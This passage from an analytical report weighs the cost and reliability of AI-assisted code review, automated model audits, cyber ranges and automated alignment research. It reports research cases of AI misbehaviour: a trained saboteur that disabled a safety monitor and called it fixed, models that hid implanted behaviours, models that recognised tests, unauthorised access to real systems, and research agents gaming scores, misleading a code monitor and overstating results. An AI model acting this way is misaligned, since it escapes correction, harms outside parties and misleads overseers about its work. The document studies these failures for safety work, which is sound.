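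Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing after submitting AI-written code. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weaker evidence that nothing got worse, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and people were looking at less of the code. A hidden security flaw could remain for years without affecting either measure.

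The study's evidence is also stronger for output than for review. To estimate AI's effect on output, He and colleagues compared each developer's work before and after they started using AI, with developers whose use had not changed as a reference. They made similar comparisons for some aspects of review, such as the time it took and the number of comments, but not for the load per reviewer or the shift to automated review. The figures for those two describe what happened at one company and can't show how much reviewing its staff would have had to do without automated reviewers. They might have had far more, or the company might have merged less code.

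Review is one of several stages that limit what companies gain from faster coding. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 developers in which AI agents raised the number of recorded code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Testing, security checks and deployment also lie between a code change and a release.

### What reviewers say about their work

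For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft interviewed 24 developers at the company and received 2,590 survey responses about how code review had changed there. Of the 322 people who answered a question about the focus of their reviews, 71% said it had shifted to higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the change because AI had removed the small faults. Others focused on the larger questions because they no longer had time to read every line.

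Among respondents who were asked, 78% said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But 56% said that keeping up with the review volume had become harder since AI began helping to write code, compared with 22% who said it had become easier. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who did not.

AI review may still save time despite that result. Suppose reviewers with ten pull requests a week don't use AI and spend 30 minutes on each, or five hours in total. Reviewers with 25 a week use AI, which cuts the time to 18 minutes each, or seven and a half hours in total. AI saves the second group five hours a week, but a survey would still show them spending more time on review than the first group. Several interviewees said they had adopted AI because they were overwhelmed. But AI review alone probably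 hasn't solved the problem of volume, since 82% of survey respondents had already used it.

Only about 9% of the people invited to the survey responded, and they also relied on memory to compare their work with the time before AI. Reviewers who say they now focus on design may not judge designs well. 47% said they now more often fall short of the thoroughness they want, and 19% said they do so less often.

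An experiment can separate the effect of the tool from the workload of the people who choose it. Yang and colleagues cite one, published in 2025, in which expert developers worked with AI-written reviews. They found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. Today's models find far more bugs, so the result may no longer hold. Until someone repeats the experiment with current models, the evidence that AI review saves time is mainly reviewers' own accounts.

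### Who explains the code

Some of the extra work comes from authors who don't understand what they submit. In the Microsoft survey, 49% said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain a change, and 26% said it had become less common. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about AI-written pull requests. Few rejected such code on principle. Respondents wanted a clear reason for the change, evidence beyond automated tests that it worked, and a person who would look after it once it was merged. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, and Rahman and colleagues call this extra work *reviewability debt*.

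Microsoft's developers rated a check before submission as one of the most helpful remedies. The code's author runs an AI review, fixes what it finds and reads the result before asking a colleague to look. This saves the reviewer from finding faults a machine could have caught and makes the author learn what the code does. It also takes the author's time, so it saves money overall only if the author can do the work faster than the reviewer could.

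Code review works less well when an agent submits the code on its own initiative. The agent can run the same checks and write an explanation, but the reviewer then has to judge whether the explanation is true. A test, or in some cases a machine-checked proof, can settle whether the code does what the explanation says. To find out whether anyone wanted the code to do that, the reviewer has to ask the people who gave the agent its task, and can only guess if the company lets agents submit code without naming such a person.

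## Red-teaming, behavioural tests and audits

Someone testing a model for unwanted behaviour has to decide what could go wrong, invent a situation in which it might, and interpret the result, whereas a code reviewer starts with a specific change to read. Wehner's forecast ranked dangerous-capability evaluations first among the safety areas, but the steps involved vary widely in cost.

Suppose the online shop wants to know whether its agent would hide a mistake from its manager.

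| Step | In the shop's case | Cost with AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to fear | Deciding that hidden mistakes are worth testing for | Mostly human time, so still expensive |
| Writing scenarios | Describing a situation in which the agent has deleted some orders and the manager asks how the day went | Cheap to fill in the details, but people still write and revise the outline |
| Running them | Playing the manager and simulating the shop's systems | Cheap for conversations, much dearer for long technical tasks |
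| Grading transcripts | Scoring each conversation for dishonesty | Cheap per transcript |
| Judging what the results show | Deciding whether three lies in 200 conversations should delay the new version | Expensive, and hard to check |

In red-teaming, a program can often do the grading, but inventing new attacks can still take people a great deal of time, as it did when testers attacked Anthropic's classifiers.

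### How Petri works

The best-documented tool for the middle steps is Petri, which Anthropic open-sourced in October 2025. A researcher begins with a *seed instruction*, usually a paragraph describing what to investigate. For the shop, the researcher might ask Petri to test whether the agent admits to deleting orders when a friendly manager asks about its day.

An AI investigator then turns the seed into a full scenario. It invents the manager, writes instructions for the target (the model under test) and makes up the results when the target tries to use a tool, such as the shop's order database. It talks to the target over many turns, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. An AI grader then reads the whole transcript and scores it on qualities such as deception and flattery. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

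Anthropic reports that Petri lets researchers test an idea with only minutes of hands-on work. Without such a tool, they have to build the simulated environment, run the model, read the transcripts and combine the results themselves. With Petri, they still have to come up with the idea and design the scenario.

In its first published run, Anthropic tested 14 models on each of 111 scenarios. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misbehaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional", because 111 scenarios cannot cover many rare situations and an AI investigator has its own limits.

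One finding from that run shows why the last step is harder to automate. Some models, placed in a fictional company, tried to report their employer for wrongdoing, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. The researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time and found that the models' decisions depended heavily on how much freedom their instructions gave them and whether the company's leaders were involved. Petri made each comparison cheap to run, but people had to think of the right comparisons.

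### What one audit costs

In 2026 Meridian Labs took over development of Petri from Anthropic. It works on the tool with the Red Team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anyone can now use more than 170 ready-made seeds and 38 scoring criteria, so a new user pays little of the set-up cost. Sharing of this kind made a large difference in Svanberg and colleagues' estimates.

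The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, gives no price in dollars. It describes a full run of all the seeds, with up to 30 turns each, as typically "a few hours and a non-trivial API spend", meaning a noticeable bill from the model providers. The table gives a rough estimate based on invented but plausible figures. It assumes that each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, that the investigator and the target both reread everything at each turn, and that all three models cost $3 per million tokens read. It ignores the smaller number of tokens the models write and any savings from storing earlier computation.

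| | 30 turns | 15 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the investigator reads | 465,000 | 120,000 |
| Tokens the target reads | 465,000 | 120,000 |
| Tokens the grader reads | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Cost per scenario | $2.88 | $0.77 |
| Cost of 170 scenarios | about $490 | about $130 |

Halving the number of turns cuts the cost by almost three-quarters, which fits the advice in Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* that limiting turns is one of the two main ways to control cost. Grading costs little because the grader reads each transcript only once. A grader ten times as expensive would raise the cost per scenario from $2.88 to $3.69, so it makes sense to follow Meridian Labs' advice and use the strongest model available as the grader.

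Checking the results can easily cost more than producing them. If a person paid $150 an hour spent 15 minutes on each of the 20 highest-scoring transcripts, that would add $750 to the $490.

### How often an AI investigator finds a hidden behaviour

To measure how often an AI investigator overlooks something, researchers need models whose faults they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to confess. After the most thorough version of this training, the models confessed in response to only about 1% or 2% of direct questions, depending on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour.

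An AI investigator then examined each model and submitted up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. That came to 11,648 investigations, more than anyone would pay people to do.

| Tools the investigator had | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | Found the behaviour in about 37% of attempts |
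| Conversation, plus a second model that produces many varied prompts | Over 50% with the two best tools of this kind |
| Activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations | Better than conversation alone on 8 of 14 behaviours in one group of models, including 88% against 0% for opposition to AI regulation |
| Steering, which alters the target's activations as it answers | Better than conversation alone on 6 behaviours |
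| Two other methods of reading the target's internal activations | Limited help, with occasional clear successes |

The investigator usually found behaviours that appeared in almost every reply, such as flattery, but often missed those that depended on the situation. For example, one model gave glowing feedback only to people who seemed to work at Anthropic, so an investigator that never mentioned Anthropic did not trigger the behaviour.

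Sheshadri and colleagues also tested what each tool revealed without an investigator. Some tools reliably produced the crucial evidence, yet the investigator did no better when it had them. Sometimes it used a good tool only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. At other times it followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and took it for an incidental quirk. The researchers concluded that verifying evidence was harder than uncovering it. This supports the view that checking is the scarce resource, although here the checker was an AI.

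These success rates are generous because each attempt gets ten guesses, at most one of which describes the implanted behaviour. In real use, somebody would have to find out which guess, if any, is right. At a success rate of 37%, a person would check about 27 guesses for every hidden behaviour found, and at 50% they would check 20. The benchmark also contains no normal models, so it cannot measure how often an investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. The results date from March 2026, though, and newer models are probably better investigators.

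### Three saboteurs and two benign models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports a test that did include benign models. The researchers work at Anthropic, which uses Claude to help develop its successors and so needs to know whether a model is undermining that work. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two versions without that training. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur changed it so that it checked for nothing, then reported that it was fixed.

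Anthropic's own version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who normally does this job before a release then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs, and judged them all correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two.

The audit took two hours of human time, whereas spending five minutes on every transcript would have taken 175 hours. The automated part would have failed without the researcher, because its summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The AI grader scored almost all the individual transcripts correctly, but the system lost the evidence when it combined the results.

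For example, suppose harmless and mildly odd transcripts score 3 out of 10 on average, and 20 of 2,100 contain blatant sabotage and score 10. The average rises from 3 to 3.07, which looks like noise. The researcher found the evidence by opening the highest-scoring transcripts, and a score for bizarre behaviour was especially useful. Finding the highest-scoring transcripts is easy to automate, but deciding what they mean is harder, because one of the benign models also gave a false and misleading report in one conversation.

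Treutlein and colleagues point out that their automated system would have succeeded alone if the benign models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones. All five test models misbehaved more than usual, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Human help may therefore be less necessary in an ordinary audit than it was in this trial.

A far greater limitation is that the saboteurs were overt. The researchers did not train them to hide from an audit, and they sometimes stated their goal in their private notes. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the investigator more chances to catch them. A careful saboteur could do slightly poor work that looks like honest error. No single transcript would then prove sabotage, so an auditor would have to compare average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated investigators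 make such comparisons effectively.

Five models are also a small sample. An auditor who catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch three out of three about once in 20 trials. The trial is good evidence that the process can find a model that doesn't try to hide, but how often it would do so remains uncertain.

### Errors by AI graders

Besides averaging, the grader's own judgement is a source of error, and it matters more as fewer people read the transcripts. Meridian Labs warns that weak graders produce noisy scores that can hide real differences between models. It advises comparing two models under the same criteria rather than relying on the absolute scores. If a grader is slightly too harsh on every model, the error mostly cancels out in a comparison, but it remains when a developer has to decide whether a single model is safe enough to release.

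A low score can also mean the test failed. If the investigator gets stuck repeating itself, the target may never face the situation the seed describes. Petri's grader therefore also scores the investigator, and Meridian Labs recommends discarding or repeating failed audits before reading the other scores.

Another precaution is to use several graders. For its January 2026 results, Anthropic ran 181 seeds with each of two investigators, one built on Claude and one on GPT, and had three models from different developers grade each transcript. That gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target. Grading is the cheapest part of an audit, so tripling it costs little, but the graders may share blind spots, as AI code reviewers may.

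### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Many capable models can tell when somebody is testing them, and some then behave better. Anthropic qualified Claude Sonnet 4.5's good result in the first Petri run because the model often speculated about whether it was in a test.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced two remedies. A classifier checks each message the investigator is about to send and triggers a rewrite if the message looks unrealistic. Anthropic's researchers also revised the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places, removing wording that suggested nobody was watching, and making opportunities to misbehave less obvious. Some clues must stay, because a test of whether a model abuses secret information has to include some.

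The table shows the median fall in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested.

| Change | Relative fall |
|---|---|
| Rewritten seeds only | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier only | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

If a model had remarked on the test in 40 of 100 conversations, a fall of 47.3% would still leave about 21. The measure also counts only cases where a model says it recognises the test. Anthropic expected the changes to reduce recognition that models don't voice too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

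The changes also led several models to take less drastic action on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it was now so well hidden. A lower score could therefore mean better behaviour or a test too subtle to work. Somebody has to read transcripts to find out which, so greater realism makes tests more expensive to check as well as to set up.

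Even experts with full transcripts can disagree about why a model behaved well. In 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. Repeating the test would not settle the question, because both explanations predict good results.

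A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Its belief that it was in a test may have made its behaviour worse, and outsiders bore the loss. The cost rule should count such losses for any test in which an agent could do real damage. Preventing them requires careful isolation, which someone also has to build and check.

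### Longer tests and shorter lives

Tests of what an agent can do by itself are getting more expensive, and may take days, while a conversation with a chatbot takes minutes. The clearest recent figures come from AISI's *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that an agent tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, beat the institute's hardest range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

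| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median computing cost | $429 | $168 |

At $168, one run costs nearly 60 times as much as the invented estimate for a Petri scenario. An evaluation with 50 such tasks, each repeated 12 times, would cost about $100,000. A run is still cheap compared with a human expert. The Decoder reports AISI's estimate that an expert would need about 20 hours for an earlier, easier range called The Last Ones. At $150 an hour, that would cost $3,000.

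The $168 covers only the model's attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Even so, a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and its staff had to judge how far that affected the result.

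AISI has not published what the range cost to build. If three engineers worked on it for five months at $20,000 a month each, it cost $300,000. That is about $13,000 for each of the 23 successful runs, far more than the computing cost. Further use would lower the figure, but the head of AISI said it had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

Once every leading model passes a test, the test is saturated. It no longer shows which model is more capable, or how much more capable the next one will be. When tests saturate quickly, the set-up cost F in the cost rule becomes a recurring cost. A $300,000 range that stayed useful for five years, the lifetime Svanberg and colleagues assumed for their vision systems, would cost $60,000 a year. AISI's report on Zero Energy came eight months after its report that a model had completed The Last Ones. If a $300,000 range had to be replaced every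 eight months, it would cost $450,000 a year.

Other tests have lost their usefulness in the same way. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. Updating a test with new flaws is probably cheaper than designing a new network, because researchers and companies keep publishing them. But somebody has to repeat the work every few months and confirm that each new flaw makes a fair problem.

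AISI can still use a saturated range to test weaker models, including those with downloadable weights, which The Decoder puts about four months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. It can also record how fast and how cheaply a model succeeds, as it did for the two Astra models. Finally, it can make the range harder by adding active defenders (people or programs that respond to an intruder), which AISI notes its ranges have lacked. This would make the test more realistic, but also more expensive to build and run.

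AI could lower these costs by building the tests, as Hobbhahn expects, but a mistake in a cyber range can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Experts therefore still have to check what the AI has built, including checking for unintended routes into the network.

### Dividing an audit between people and AI

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (September 2026), Park, Barreto and colleagues designed a system for auditing AI shopping assistants and assigned each step of the audit to a person, an AI agent or both. They designed it after 15 consultations with three practitioners.

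| Activity | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to try | AI suggests, a person decides |
| Reading the replies and deciding what to do next | Person |
| Spotting possible failures | AI flags, a person confirms |
| Writing the report | AI drafts, a person edits |
| Grouping the findings of many audits | AI |
| Deciding which findings matter | Person |

In an experiment, 71 people audited a shopping assistant with and without help from AI agents. With the agents, their average success rate in provoking a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. They also tried a wider range of approaches, although the agents' suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next.

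The same experiment casts doubt on the rows in the table that combine AI and people. Auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. Some of those drafts may have needed no change, but if people confirm whatever the AI flags, their review takes time and adds little assurance. In the cost rule, v looks low because the checking is light, and e may be higher than anyone realises. Code reviewers who approve more and comment less as they gain experience may have the same problem.

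Park and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, with its reasoning switched off, so current models would probably make better suggestions. Better suggestions might not end the over-reliance, since people have less reason to look closely at drafts that are usually right. The experiment compared the complete system only with no assistance, so it cannot show whether a fully automated audit would have found more.

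Interviews with four practitioners who might use such audits suggest further costs. They wanted to know what an audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after fixing the fault. They also regarded the auditing agents as AI systems that someone has to maintain and evaluate.

### Expert review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the largest-scale example of the final step, judging what all the results show. Its argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, rests on eight claims. One is that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, based partly on Anthropic's behavioural audits. Another is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, though no test measures this. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

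Anthropic had Claude review the assessment and included the result. It also engaged outside experts. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well.

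The difference matters because reassurance based on limited capabilities weakens with every new model. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Automated tests supplied some of the evidence for these judgements, but people had to decide how much it proved.

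This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted it but did neither. Nobody knows how often expert reviewers miss a real danger, and there are no known answers on which to test them. The report's critics see the same weakness in automated tests.

Expert review becomes more important when tests saturate. The ai.rud.is commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research no longer distinguish between models, and that the company was less sure of its "low" rating for that risk. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

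METR had much more access to private data for that work. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. An AI system could summarise such evidence cheaply, but there would be no agreed answer to check its conclusion against.

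Preparing for an outside review can also expose mistakes in automated work. When Anthropic first looked for incidents in its hacking tests, AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. They missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic's staff discovered that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to all 481 million transcripts, using a cascade. A simple first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude. At the hypothetical cost of 5 cents per transcript, having Claude read these would cost $460,000, compared with $24 million for reading them all. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

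## Safety research that can be scored automatically

When an audit finds a fault, somebody still has to work out how to fix it. If the online shop's agent hides its mistakes, researchers might try dozens of ways of training it to admit them. Hobbhahn and Carlsmith expected AI to take over this kind of work early if a program could score each attempt. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 tested that expectation by letting AI agents propose ideas, run experiments and improve on the results. In both, the agents scored higher than human researchers.

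### Nine agents and one number

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model's often incorrect answers. The weak model represents people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Wen and colleagues measured success by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

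PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the same student achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best score is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. Wen and colleagues call such a task *outcome-gradable* because a program can score the result against a known target.

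Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. Each started from a different vague suggestion, and they shared code and findings. Together they worked 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The hourly price makes the agents look cheaper than they were, because they worked so many hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic quotes for human researchers in its later study, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, plus the computing for their experiments. The agents therefore cost about as much as the people and made much more progress.

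### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents also found ways to cheat. In a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. In a coding task, agents had to predict whether a program was correct, but some ran it against tests instead. Others trained the same method repeatedly with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.

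Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system, which allowed unlimited submissions. They changed one answer at a time and resubmitted. If the score rose, the new answer was right. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

Wen and colleagues had worked hard to prevent cheating, but none of them had predicted these methods. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected and used the chat task for the main result because it was the hardest to cheat on. But the agents still received repeated scores on the same test questions, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

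Results on other tasks were uneven. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method from the chat task scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about double the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' better ideas, with a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production systems. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect their implementation was at fault, and one trial is too few to tell. But they also found that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given. A developer that has paid for one search may therefore have to pay for another on the model it wants to improve.

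### Making the score harder to cheat

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) covered ten faults, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one graphics processor (GPU).

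Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined the scores from three to five public benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, an ordinary average gives 53%, but the geometric mean gives zero. This prevents an agent from scoring well by improving only on the easiest benchmarks.

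Chen and colleagues also tested each fault in new circumstances, using one benchmark whose existence they kept secret from the agents. For example, the hidden benchmark for planted instructions used an agent working with tools, unlike the visible ones. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden data.

A capability check rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This guarded against fixes that make a model safe but useless, such as making it refuse every request. Because each test had only 200 to 300 questions, a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before the check rejected the method. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all ten passed. As Chen and colleagues say, the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show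 that the model's abilities are unchanged.

Finally, a code monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 read each program before it ran. It rejected programs that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. A second monitor compared the code with a description the agent had written, so that people could learn what the method did without reading the code. The agent had to file this description before seeing its score, so it could not invent a rationale afterwards.

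The winning methods closed from 26% of the gap (for flattery) to 96% (for exploiting flaws in a stated goal). The top method also improved the result on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a final test with Petri, the trained models behaved better than the originals on almost every fault. These results are much stronger grounds for trusting the score than the April study had. However, methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

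Chen and colleagues scanned all 1,601 attempts for cheating and excluded 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the code monitor. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three attempts for its fault. The scan used the same model as the agents, so it may have missed cheating that the model doesn't classify as cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the scan caught most of the cheating, because the agents' reasoning tended to reveal it, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

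### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it.

The contest favored the agents because they made roughly 150 attempts per fault and saw a score after each one, while the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be inflated by luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The geometric mean probably contributed to this, since failing a single benchmark makes the whole score zero, and such a failure is hard to avoid without a trial run.

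The averages also overstate the agents' lead. On deception, the agents' winning method closed 82% of the gap, while the six human ideas closed 20% on average. But Anthropic reports that the winning method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

Another experiment gives better evidence on whether agents need human ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups performed about equally well. The agents were working on faults with a large published literature, and they relied on it heavily. For flattery, 98% of their methods followed one published technique. Human ideas might help more with a fault that nobody has studied.

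In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than the April trial on Claude Sonnet 4. However, the trial used Petri for both the score the agent was trying to raise and the final result, so it lacked the independent test that made the main experiment convincing.

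### Why one agent costs $22 an hour and another $4

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, against the $150 they pay a human researcher. The $4 covers only the agent's own computing, while the April figure of $22 also includes training models in the agent's experiments. The studies also used different Claude models and different tasks, so the $18 difference does not measure the cost of training.

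A developer planning such a project needs a cost estimate that includes training, because an agent has to try a method to score it. For one fault in the August study, five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each would cost $960. About 160 attempts at half an hour each would take 80 GPU-hours, which adds $320 if a GPU costs $4 an hour. The search would cost about $1,300 in total, plus the computing for scoring. Eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200 and produce one untested idea.

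The search itself is very cheap on those figures, but neither hourly rate includes the work of the people who built the environment, chose the benchmarks and investigated the cheating. Most of that work falls under the set-up cost F and the checking cost v in the cost rule.

### Research without a reliable score

Claude Opus 4.8 did very well in the August study but badly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave it questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has shifted. The agent had six days per question, $3,000 for its own computing, and GPU time for experiments. The original authors graded its papers as they would a conference submission.

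The agents did all the engineering. They debugged their GPU systems, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, then dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer called it "highly non-scientific" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed.

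AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults while the agents were working. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues warn that they can't tell whether AI is better at judging research than doing it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

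The study also shows how expensive checking can be without an automatic score. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget, while a thorough review took an expert days. At $150 an hour, two eight-hour days of review would cost $2,400, more than the agent spent on computing. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the result.

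A numerical target does not guarantee success either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, nearly 40 times the estimated training time for one fault in the August study. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what such a model could do.

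The results probably differ from the August study's because the problems were different. Chen and colleagues chose small models with plenty of room to improve, and the literature already contained useful remedies. Epoch AI asked for something new that would beat a strong existing method. A score helps an agent choose among ideas, but the agent still has to come up with one that works.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best outcome. This was the most common form of cheating in the August study. Fable's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them, so people had to check every result. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 114 of 135 AI-generated papers had integrity defects in a different test at Carnegie Mellon University.

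Newer models may do better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure. GPT-6 Astra did best in Epoch AI's test, but it had probably seen the human technique during training, so its score is weak evidence that it can invent techniques itself.

### Errors that nobody notices

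Bowkis and colleagues worry about research that is wrong but passes review, since a failed paper does little harm if an expert rejects it. They call a task *fuzzy* if it has no clear criteria for success, and *hard to supervise* if human judgement of the result is also systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a picture is fuzzy but easy to supervise, whereas deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe is hard to supervise.

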